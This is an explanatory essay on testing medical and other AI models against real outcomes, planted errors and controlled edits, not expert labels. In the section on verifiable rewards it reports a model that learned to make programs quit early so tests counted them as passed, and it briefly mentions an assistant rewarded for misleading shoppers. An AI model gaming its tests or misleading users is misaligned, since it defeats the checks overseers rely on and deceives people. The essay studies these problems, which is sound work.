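If every worker on the child-abuse hotline overlooks the same sign of danger, comparing their decisions will not reveal the oversight, but what later happens to the children might. An outcome is something that happens to the person, such as a heart attack or the spread of a tumour, rather than something an expert wrote about the case. Developers can train a model on outcomes instead of expert labels, which can keep the experts' shared errors out of the model. They can also test any model on outcomes, including one trained on expert labels. Testing does not change the model, but it can show which errors the model has inherited.

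Isaksen and colleagues see little point in comparing a model with human experts when a better standard than expert opinion exists. Their example is software for detecting structural heart problems on chest X-rays. Researchers compared it with radiologists, although the accepted standard is a cardiologist's reading of an ultrasound scan.

### A model trained on patients' pain

Osteoarthritis gradually damages the joints, and radiologists grade its severity in a knee X-ray from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from knee damage that the grade misses. Researchers developed the scale decades ago by studying white British people, so it could miss causes of pain that are more common in other groups. A model trained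 to copy radiologists' grades would miss them too.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses a 2021 study in which Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a network to predict patients' own reports of pain from knee X-rays. The X-rays came from 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. At up to five visits over four years, they completed a questionnaire that scored each knee from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The researchers developed the network on 25,049 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations from the other 1,295.

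In the test group, Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse on average than other patients' scores. The researchers then compared patients whose knees were equally severe according to the radiologists or according to the network:

| Measure of severity held equal | Remaining racial gap in pain (points) | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% |
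| Network's prediction from the X-ray | 6.1 | 43% |

The network explained 4.7 times as much of the gap as the grade did (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). It also explained more of the gap between poorer and richer patients (32%, compared with 16% for the grade) and between patients with and without a college degree (30%, compared with 8%).

This network would have looked poor if judged by its agreement with radiologists. When the researchers sorted its predictions into five grades, only 49% matched the radiologists' grades. Yet the predictions accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades. Among patients with equal pain at the first visit, a prediction one standard deviation worse was also associated with 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits.

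The choice of patients still mattered when the network was trained on outcomes. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on diverse groups of the same size. Radiologists' judgments also partly shaped the network, because the researchers trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features the radiologists had recorded, as well as pain. They did this to steer it towards medically meaningful features.

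### Whether the pain comes from the knee

A knee X-ray can predict pain through clues that are unrelated to the knee. This weakens the inference, made in slides the National Academies published about the study, that if a knee image predicts pain, the pain is in the knee and not in the patient's head or way of coping. Researchers at Dartmouth Health trained models on X-rays from the same project to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, although nothing in a knee joint shows what someone drinks. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024) reports that a network could identify, with over 95% accuracy, which clinical centre had taken one of these X-rays. If patients at one centre are poorer or in more pain, a network can predict pain partly by recognising the centre.

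To check for this, Pierson and colleagues trained the network on four of the five centres and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each centre. On average, the network still explained 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the radiologists' grade. Its predictions also remained informative after they adjusted for race, income, education, body weight and recruitment site. These checks make a crude shortcut unlikely to be the whole explanation, but nobody knows which features of the knee the network uses. Grote and Keeling point out that the researchers assumed a cause inside the knee without giving a causal explanation.

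A more basic objection is that pain is different from joint damage. Some people with badly damaged knees feel little pain, and others with nearly normal X-rays feel a lot. The patient is the best authority on how much a knee hurts, but not on what is wrong with it or whether an operation would help. If surgeons used the network's severity measure instead of the radiologists' grade, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. The study could not determine whether those operations would relieve the pain.

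### Prostate cancer over a decade

Long follow-up can show whether a tumour will do harm, which a pathologist's label cannot. In 2022 a team led by Andre Esteva published a model trained and tested on the outcomes of men with prostate cancer. The team had digital images of biopsies from 5,654 men in five randomised trials, with a median follow-up of 11.4 years. The model learned to predict events such as the spread of the cancer and death from it. On men held out from training, it was 9–15% better, in relative terms, than the risk groups doctors commonly use at separating those who would do well from those who would do badly.

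A model trained this way is not rewarded for calling a harmless tumour dangerous, even if every pathologist would agree. But experts still influenced the model, because its inputs included pathologists' grades as well as images, and the trials enrolled only men with diagnosed cancer. The men also received radiotherapy, so the model learned how patients fare after treatment, not what their tumours would have done untreated.

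### Cancers found between screenings

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast screening on outcomes by randomly assigning women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it.

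The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. A radiologist's mistaken "normal" cannot hide such a cancer for good, because the woman may find a lump and see a doctor. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results for 105,915 women:

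| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they did. The trial therefore did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, but it did show that AI-supported screening was not much worse at preventing them and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

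The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity can rise even when interval cancers don't fall. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers, meaning screen-detected plus interval cancers, that screening found. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some may have been overdiagnosed. If the number of interval cancers had not fallen, the extra detections would still have raised sensitivity to 78%.

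MASAI compared two ways of organising screening, so it provides little evidence of how the software would perform alone. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) lists other limits: one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine, and fairly experienced radiologists. But random assignment made the comparison fair without anyone having to decide what each mammogram showed. If the software had learned errors from its training labels, any resulting harm could show up as additional interval cancers.

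### Biopsies only for the patients experts suspect

Most tests on outcomes use hospital records, where an expert's decision often determined which patients' outcomes became known. In the invented set of 1,000 scans, experts mistake atypical disease for healthy tissue and make random errors on 5% of scans. Suppose the hospital takes a biopsy only when one expert calls the scan positive, and a developer uses those biopsies to test the copying model.

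| Kind of scan | Number | Biopsied | Diseased on biopsy | Flagged by the copying model and diseased on biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 800 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical disease | 150 | 142.5 | 142.5 | 142.5 |
| Atypical disease | 50 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 185 | 145 | 142.5 |

The model flagged 142.5 of the 145 patients whose biopsies show disease, or 98%, but it finds only 75% of all patients with disease. Every biopsy result is correct, but the 98% leaves out 47 or 48 patients with atypical disease who never had a biopsy. Computer scientists call such outcomes selective labels, because they exist only for the cases an expert chose to test, treat or release.

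The experts' random slips make a correction possible. If a patient whose scan looks healthy to experts has a 5% chance of being biopsied, each one who is biopsied can represent 20 patients whose scans look the same. Weighting the 40 healthy and 2.5 atypical biopsied patients by 20, and the 142.5 typical ones by 1/0.95, recovers the original 800 healthy, 50 atypical and 150 typical patients. The copying model's estimated sensitivity is then 150/200, which is the correct 75%.

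This works only if the slips are random. If the expert ordered a biopsy because she had felt a lump, the patients with biopsies are sicker than others with similar scans, and the weighting exaggerates how common the disease is. Every kind of scan must also have some chance of leading to a biopsy. If experts never slipped, none of the atypical patients would have a biopsy, and weighting could not correct for their absence. Even when both conditions hold, the correction here depends on two or three patients, so a real study would need far more scans.

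### Following up the patients experts cleared

Breast screening partly avoids selective labels because women whom radiologists clear return for later screenings. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed 115,973 British women and counted 2,001 cancers. Readers found 876 at the original screening, another 336 appeared before the next screening, and 789 were found at that next screening. A test limited to the cancers readers caught at the original screening would have left out more than half.

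Not all the later cancers were reading errors, since some may have been invisible or absent at the first screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 31% and none in 69%. These findings are also expert judgements, so the 69% may include mammograms with signs that radiologists do not know how to recognise.

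Follow-up can also reveal cases where experts wrongly overrule a model. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, AI replaced the second reader, and 22 readers settled disputed cases from a group of 50,000 women. They corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled its warnings about some women who later turned out to have cancer. A tester who treated the readers' final decisions as correct would have counted those warnings as errors.

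Showing that a warning was false also takes time. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* examined mammograms that two radiologists had cleared but AI had placed in the riskiest 5%. The researchers required two further clear screenings, with up to six years of follow-up, to be sure that the women had no cancer.

A better test can provide answers sooner. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial for women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared but whom AI rated as high-risk. Women who had an extra MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure". The scans check some of the radiologists' negative decisions, but only for women the AI rated as high-risk. To estimate how much cancer both the radiologists and the AI miss, researchers would also have to scan a random sample of women with low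 AI scores.

### Heart attacks among patients nobody tested

In a 2022 study, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer dealt with selective labels in emergency medicine. Emergency doctors must decide which patients to test for blocked heart arteries. Only the patients they test have results, so a model trained on those results might be wrong about the patients they didn't test.

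Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on patients who had been tested for blocked arteries, to predict which tests would lead to treatment, such as a stent to hold an artery open. They then applied it to untested patients and checked the records for heart attacks, other serious heart problems and deaths in the following weeks. Such events can appear in the records even if no doctor suspected a blocked artery. Doctors had tested many patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and these tests seldom found anything to treat. Doctors had also left many patients whom the model rated as high-risk untested, and some of them went on to have heart attacks or die.

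A doctor may have good reasons not to test a high-risk patient, for instance if the patient is too frail for treatment. The researchers therefore excluded very old and gravely ill patients. They also compared patients who arrived during shifts when doctors tested more with those who arrived when doctors tested less. Patients do not choose their shift, so the two groups should be similar. High-risk patients were less likely to die if they arrived when doctors were testing more, but extra testing brought no clear benefit to low-risk patients. The model had therefore identified people whom the doctors were wrong to leave untested.

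Studies of bail use a similar design. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only released defendants can fail to appear in court. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, so the outcomes were known, and had a model choose the riskiest to detain until it had detained as many people as a stricter judge would. This let them compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear under the model and under the stricter judge.

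The comparison assumes that lenient and strict decision-makers differ mainly in where they draw the line. David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu found that this assumption fails for radiologists diagnosing pneumonia in American veterans' hospitals. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, judging by patients who soon returned with pneumonia. They would have missed fewer if the radiologists had differed only in caution. Differences in skill accounted for 39% of the variation in diagnoses. The comparison also cannot reveal a blind spot that every doctor shares, because those cases would be missed whichever doctor the patient saw.

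### Treatment that changes the outcome

Experts can influence outcomes as well as decide who gets tested. In the 1990s, researchers trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model learned that having asthma lowered the risk. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they sent these patients straight to intensive care, and as a result they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients in most danger.

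Testing the model on held-out records would not have exposed the problem. Suppose 15 in 100 pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care and 5 in 100 die in intensive care. If doctors send all of them to intensive care, a model that predicts a 5% risk is accurate on past records and on new records from the same hospital. But if someone acts on that prediction and withholds intensive care, the risk rises to 15%. The doctors' decisions shaped the outcomes in both the training and test data, so the validation is circular even though nobody labelled a case.

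A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If doctors stop treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, the death counts as a correct prediction. To learn what would have happened if treatment had continued, researchers need patients who received different treatment for reasons unrelated to their prospects, as in a randomised trial.

### Outcomes that stand in for something else

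Developers often use the outcome that is easiest to find in their records. Grote and Keeling mention a well-known example, a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra medical care. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with measures of health. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because less was spent on Black patients with the same illnesses. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 18% to 47%.

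The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against actual costs would have revealed nothing wrong. Cost was a real outcome that did not depend on any expert's opinion about an individual scan, but the developers wanted to predict something else.

Some recorded outcomes are also expert decisions. The method De-Arteaga and colleagues developed for the child-abuse hotline learns partly from whether the authorities later removed a child from the home. A removal is another official judgement about danger, based on more information than a telephone call provides. If the authorities overlook the same sign that call workers overlook, the outcome contains the same error. In the heart study, whether a patient received a stent was also partly a doctor's choice. This is one reason the deaths and heart attacks among untested patients are stronger evidence.

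### Long waits and rare events

The men in the prostate study had been in their trials for a median of more than a decade. The first women joined MASAI in April 2021, and the results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. By the time such results arrive, treatments, scanners and the model a hospital would want to buy have often changed.

Rare outcomes require very large studies. Only 175 interval cancers occurred among the more than 100,000 women in MASAI. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. If AI-supported screening does reduce the rate from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a trial would need more than half a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction at the usual significance level.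 England's new trial, the world's largest of its kind, will include nearly 700,000 women in total over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

Data that link images to outcomes are also hard to obtain. At a 2023 conference, Obermeyer argued that machine learning should "do better than humans, not just copy them" (Allegretto, 2023, in *SIIM*). He added that regulation and the difficulty of extracting records had delayed data for a study of his on heart tracings by several years. A radiologist can label the same number of images in weeks, which helps explain why developers still rely on expert labels.

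### What experts know that the data leave out

When a model and an expert disagree, the expert may know something that the records do not contain. An emergency doctor can see that a patient is pale, or learn in conversation that the patient takes blood thinners. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test of whether experts use such information. The test does not compare the experts' accuracy with a model's, because an expert can have useful private information and still make worse predictions overall by using the rest of the evidence badly.

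They applied it to 3,617 patients who had come to three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score for such patients is based on nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and the results of two blood tests. The researchers treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome, meaning an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

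By that standard, the doctors' decisions were right only 55% of the time. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had an adverse outcome. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the adverse outcomes, compared with the doctors' 99%. Admitting only those with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time but caught only 73% of the adverse outcomes.

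The test then looked for knowledge beyond the score:

1. The researchers matched patients in pairs with the same values, or nearly the same, for all nine facts.
2. A computer swapped the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs and counted the errors again. It did this 1,000 times.
3. If the decisions contained no information beyond the nine facts, a swap should remove errors about as often as it adds them.

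In 1,000 pairs of patients matched exactly on the nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because the two patients had the same outcome or the doctors had made the same decision about both. So the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of the 44 pairs where a swap mattered, which would almost never happen by chance. No model that uses only those nine facts can capture everything the doctors knew.

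Selective labels are less of a problem here than in many hospital records, because doctors discharged some patients and could see whether they came back, and because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on urgent procedures. But only patients in hospital could have an urgent procedure, so admission may have produced some of the recorded adverse outcomes and made the doctors look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not account for decisions that affect the outcome.

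The test is useful for deciding whether to keep an expert involved, but it does not make expert labels a safe reference standard. The same doctors could know about a patient's blood thinners and still all tend to miss some other kind of bleeding.

### Programs and proofs that a computer can check

A computer can check some of a language model's work within seconds. For example, a developer can run a program written by a model against unit tests, each of which supplies an input and compares the program's output with the correct one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such checks in training, rewarding the model when its program passes so that it becomes more likely to write similar ones. This method needs no rater, so a rater's preference for confident or agreeable answers cannot affect the reward.

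In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training one version of its R1 model by rewarding it mainly for correct final answers to mathematical problems and for programs that passed tests. This stage of training used no human preferences or worked examples. The model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Unit tests check only the inputs somebody thought to include. A wrong program that passes every test gets the full reward, so training favours such programs, just as training for approval favours errors that raters miss. Models can also interfere with the tests. In 2025 OpenAI researchers described a model that learned during training to make a program quit early in a way the testing system counted as success. A developer who reports the share of tests passed is using the same source for training and validation. A hidden set of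 tests written by other people is a better check, although those people may overlook the same unusual inputs.

A correct final answer to a mathematical problem earns the same reward whether the reasoning was sound or a mistake happened to produce it. Formal proofs are a stricter test. In a language such as Lean, a proof is code, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. If the proof passes, the statement follows from the axioms, whether or not any mathematician finds the argument convincing.

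People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. In January 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Harmonic produced a Lean proof that settled a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős about when one product of factorials divides another. Erdős's original wording allowed trivial solutions, so people first had to work out what he must have meant to ask. Lean could verify the proof of the revised statement, but not whether the revision matched his intent.

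### Feedback after the consequences

Most chatbot answers have no unit test, but some have consequences that the user discovers later. The shopping assistant in *Machine Bullshit*, for example, was rewarded before customers could find out whether its claims were true.

In another 2025 paper, several of the same researchers proposed collecting feedback after the consequences of the advice are known. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, so they simulated them. The evaluator rates the assistant's advice only after reading a simulated account of what happened when the customer followed it. For example, a customer may be pleased to hear that a television supports a certain format, but less so after buying it and finding that it does not. In tests on shopping, restaurant and online course recommendations, assistants trained this way served users' goals better than assistants trained on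 immediate feedback. An evaluation with human participants confirmed the advantage.

The researchers also prove that, under their assumptions, the method can reduce the incentive to mislead even if the AI system itself simulates the consequences. But the evaluator can judge only the kinds of consequence that the simulation includes. If the simulation never shows a product breaking after a year, the evaluator cannot penalise an assistant for recommending fragile products.

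Real consequences can also mislead. Suppose 90% of people with a mild infection recover within a week whatever they do. A chatbot that recommends a useless remedy will still satisfy nine users in ten, who may credit the remedy. Users cannot see what would have happened with different advice, which is the selective labels problem again. A developer could randomly assign different advice to similar users and compare the results, if all of the advice is safe enough to try.

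Many tasks people give language models cannot be checked this way within a useful time. Nobody can run a nation's economy twice to compare two policies, and a person who chooses one career cannot know how another would have gone. Advice about a pension may take 30 years to prove right or wrong. For a summary of a disputed historical event, or an opinion on whether a research idea is promising, there may be no later event to settle the matter. Developers who train models for these tasks still depend on someone's judgement of the answers.

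## Planted errors, controlled changes and consistency tests

People can often tell how changing a question should affect the answer, even when nobody can tell whether the answer is right. Doctors set the dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, partly by body weight. Someone who does not know the right dose can still be confident that it should rise if the patient's weight is changed from 50 kg to 100 kg, and stay the same if only the patient's name is changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models answering clinical questions, uses this weight change as an example of a small, realistic edit that alters the answer.

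In a counterfactual check, the tester changes one thing about a case, or plants an answer that only the tester knows, and sees whether the judgement responds as it should. Outcome studies often depend on chance for comparable patients, such as those who happen to arrive during different doctors' shifts, but a tester can create a comparable patient by editing a line of text.

Such a check can be independent of expert labels even if the same experts design it, because people can accept a rule and still break it. Nurses may all agree that a man and a woman with identical burns need equally urgent care, yet tend to rate the woman as less urgent. If a model learned this habit from their decisions, changing only the patient's sex would reveal it.

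### Artificial lesions in real scans

Medical physicists can insert an artificial lesion into a real scan, so they know where it is without asking a radiologist. *An automated toolbox for microcalcification cluster modeling for mammographic imaging* describes software that adds clusters of tiny calcium deposits, a possible sign of cancer, to breast images. In principle, a tester could make an inserted lesion too faint for any radiologist to notice and still give a model credit for finding it. The model would get no credit if it were scored against radiologists' labels.

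Results from planted lesions mean little if the lesions do not look like natural ones. A model might miss them because they look odd, or detect them from traces the software left at their edges. *Assessment of lesion insertion tool in pelvis PET/MR data* warns that simulation tools need extensive validation against what doctors observe in real patients. Radiologists examined 40 real and 40 simulated cases to check whether the calcium clusters looked realistic. According to *MAM-E*, a radiologist with 30 years of experience could not tell computer-generated mammograms from real ones (AUC 0.49), but no radiologist had assessed the lesions that the same software added to images of healthy breasts.

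Checking whether inserted lesions look realistic brings expert judgement back in, because radiologists can only confirm that a lesion looks like the ones they know. The toolbox's malignant clusters were also built around deposits copied from real clusters, which somebody must already have found. Suppose a tester takes healthy scans like those in the invented set of 1,000 and inserts 100 lesions, all modelled on the typical form of the disease. The copying model flags all 100, although it misses a quarter of real patients with the disease. Inserting the atypical form would expose the problem, but experts who mistake that form for healthy tissue would not think to insert it.

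### Wrong scores planted among right ones

Planted errors can also test the people who check an AI system, as Wu's secretly swapped choices did. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos unaided. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had raised or lowered some of the system's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the system could be wrong, but did not mention the tampering.

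The experts rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, averaging 2.73 for 26 planted errors and 3.85 for 80 scores that were about right. A planted error received less agreement than a correct score about 77% of the time (AUC 0.77). One researcher, who had already seen the system's comments, decided which scores were right, but the AUC hardly changed when the experts' unaided ratings were used as the standard instead.

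If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. If one in ten of the system's scores is badly wrong, then by Bayes' rule an expert's objection raises the chance of a serious error from 10% to 33%, while the absence of an objection lowers it only to about 6%. An expert's approval is therefore weak reassurance here. The experts caught large errors more often, with 55% of those that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off.

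The experts changed 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. The low figure for planted errors is not a failure in itself, because keeping a rating is sensible when the system's score is wrong. Of the revisions made after a planted error, 17% moved towards the false score and away from the right one. A developer who recorded only the final ratings would miss most of what the experts noticed, because they expressed their doubts mainly in the agreement ratings.

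The planted errors were probably easier to catch than natural ones, because Dong and colleagues kept only errors that an expert could verify from the video itself, without outside knowledge. One video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase, a natural error that took outside knowledge to detect. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system flagged the mistake. A catch rate measured on planted errors is therefore weak evidence of how often mistakes like this one would be caught.

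### Answers rewritten to change one feature

Instead of planting an error, a tester can change a feature that should not affect the judgement. Ordinary comparisons between chatbot answers are poorly suited to this because the answers differ in many ways at once. A longer answer, for example, is often more complete too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature and built the pairs in three steps:

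1. GPT-4o answered the question.
2. It rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, for example by making it longer.
3. It rewrote the new version to weaken the feature again.

The researchers compared the second version with the third and left out the original. Rewriting can also change other features of an answer, such as making the phrasing smoother, and comparing two rewritten answers helps keep these changes from being mistaken for an effect of length.

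Four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, scored each pair. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority choice was the standard. For the technical questions used to study vagueness, those three people were researchers on the project.

The models preferred the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. They preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, so they differed from people more on length than on structure, even though their preference for structure was stronger. They chose answers full of jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

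Some of this probably came from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training comparisons and found that when only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. A model that learns the most common choice can then pick the structured answer almost every time, just as the copying model always repeats a mistake that experts make only most of the time.

To correct the models, the researchers took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label, so the answer with the feature was always the rejected one. They then trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these additional pairs per feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

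| Feature | Change in how often models preferred it | Change in disagreement with people (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

After training on the new examples, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and they did about as well as before on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. But only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than chance would produce. The models chose long answers much less often but agreed with people only slightly more, so many of the verdicts that changed must have been on pairs where the models had already agreed with people. Disagreement about structure and sycophancy may have risen.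 The models had originally chosen answers with lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often than people did, and the new examples made them choose both less.

It is hard to change only one feature of an answer. In the paper's example of varying length, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, and the long one adds that people should jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day, which some readers would find useful. The test also used human choices to decide how much each feature should count. If people overrate tidy lists, a model that overrates them equally will appear to have no fault.

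### Swapping a patient's sex

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, ran a similar test on emergency cases. They wrote short patient descriptions from a Boston hospital's records, giving each patient a made-up first name. They then wrote a second version of 9,346 of these descriptions, changing the patient's sex and first name to match but keeping the complaint, vital signs, history and medication the same. Five language models assigned each patient to one of five levels of urgency.

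The swap changed the assigned level in 9.9% of pairs for the most consistent model and 43.8% for the least consistent. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer in 12.0% of pairs, and in those pairs it rated the woman less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. Among patients with chest pain, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10.

Hospital outcomes did not reveal this. Among patients whom DeepSeek placed at the same level, the shares of women and men the hospital had admitted never differed by more than 1.3 percentage points. The swap also cannot show where a bias came from. In human care for heart attacks, the best-documented disparities affect younger women most. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 Nano showed no bias against women under 45 but a clear bias against women aged 65 and over, so their bias does not look like a simple copy of doctors' habits.

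Other researchers have varied more than the patient's sex. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study that gave each of 1,000 emergency cases 32 different patient backgrounds. The nine models in that study recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for patients labelled LGBTQIA+ as for others, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o.

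If the tester knows the diagnosis, a swap can also show which version the model got wrong. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports a test of three models on 286 radiology cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Accuracy differed significantly between some groups, but not when the models reasoned step by step. In Young and Matthews's study, by contrast, step-by-step reasoning made four of the five models change their answers far more often.

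### Telling a real effect from a reaction to wording

Language models also react to changes in wording, so a changed answer does not prove that the feature caused it. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. It changed its answer on 14.1% when they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning. They recommend comparing each swap with rewordings that alter a similar amount of text. When they did this for an earlier study of gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect, none of them about gender.

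The direction of the changes can be better evidence than their number. If a model merely reacts to wording, its changes should disadvantage women about as often as men. Young and Matthews also replaced a patient's name with another of the same sex and race. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer in 9.9% of cases, not far below the 12.0% for the full swap, but these changes went equally in both directions. When they changed the stated sex and kept the name, the model rated the woman as less urgent 1.57 times as often as the man. Much of its inconsistency was therefore probably noise, combined with a real bias against women.

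Counting changed answers can also miss a real effect. Yang and colleagues asked a model whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Rewriting a man's biography as a woman's lowered the odds the model gave to "professor" by about 40%, but rarely changed the answer because the model was usually very confident already.

A model can also appear fair because its answers barely depend on the patient's details. When Young and Matthews told Gemini 3 Flash to reason step by step, it put 93% of patients in the most urgent level. The few ratings that changed with the patient's sex favoured neither sex, but the model's ratings had almost no relation to the hospital's original ones (kappa 0.006). Testers can guard against this by also changing details that should affect the answer. *DeVisE* (2025) changes one item at a time in a patient's notes, either a demographic detail or a vital sign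 such as blood pressure, so testers can compare how much each affects a model's response.

### Answers that cannot all be right

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) presents tests for questions that people cannot reliably answer. The tester asks the model several questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. If the model's answers violate that relationship, at least one must be wrong.

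Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a candidate will win an election and, when asked separately, 0.5 that the candidate will not. The two should add up to 1 but add up to 1.2. Someone could exploit this by selling the model two tickets at its own prices, a 70-cent ticket that pays $1 if the candidate wins and a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if the candidate does not. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever happens.

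The model has made a mistake, but we can't tell where from the two numbers alone. The table shows how far off each number would be for different values of the correct probability of a win.

| Correct probability of a win | Error in the 0.7 | Error in the 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two errors always total at least 0.2, but the total could be much larger. Changing the answers to 0.6 and 0.4 would make them consistent. However, if the correct probability of a win were 0.9, this change would move the forecast of a win further from it.

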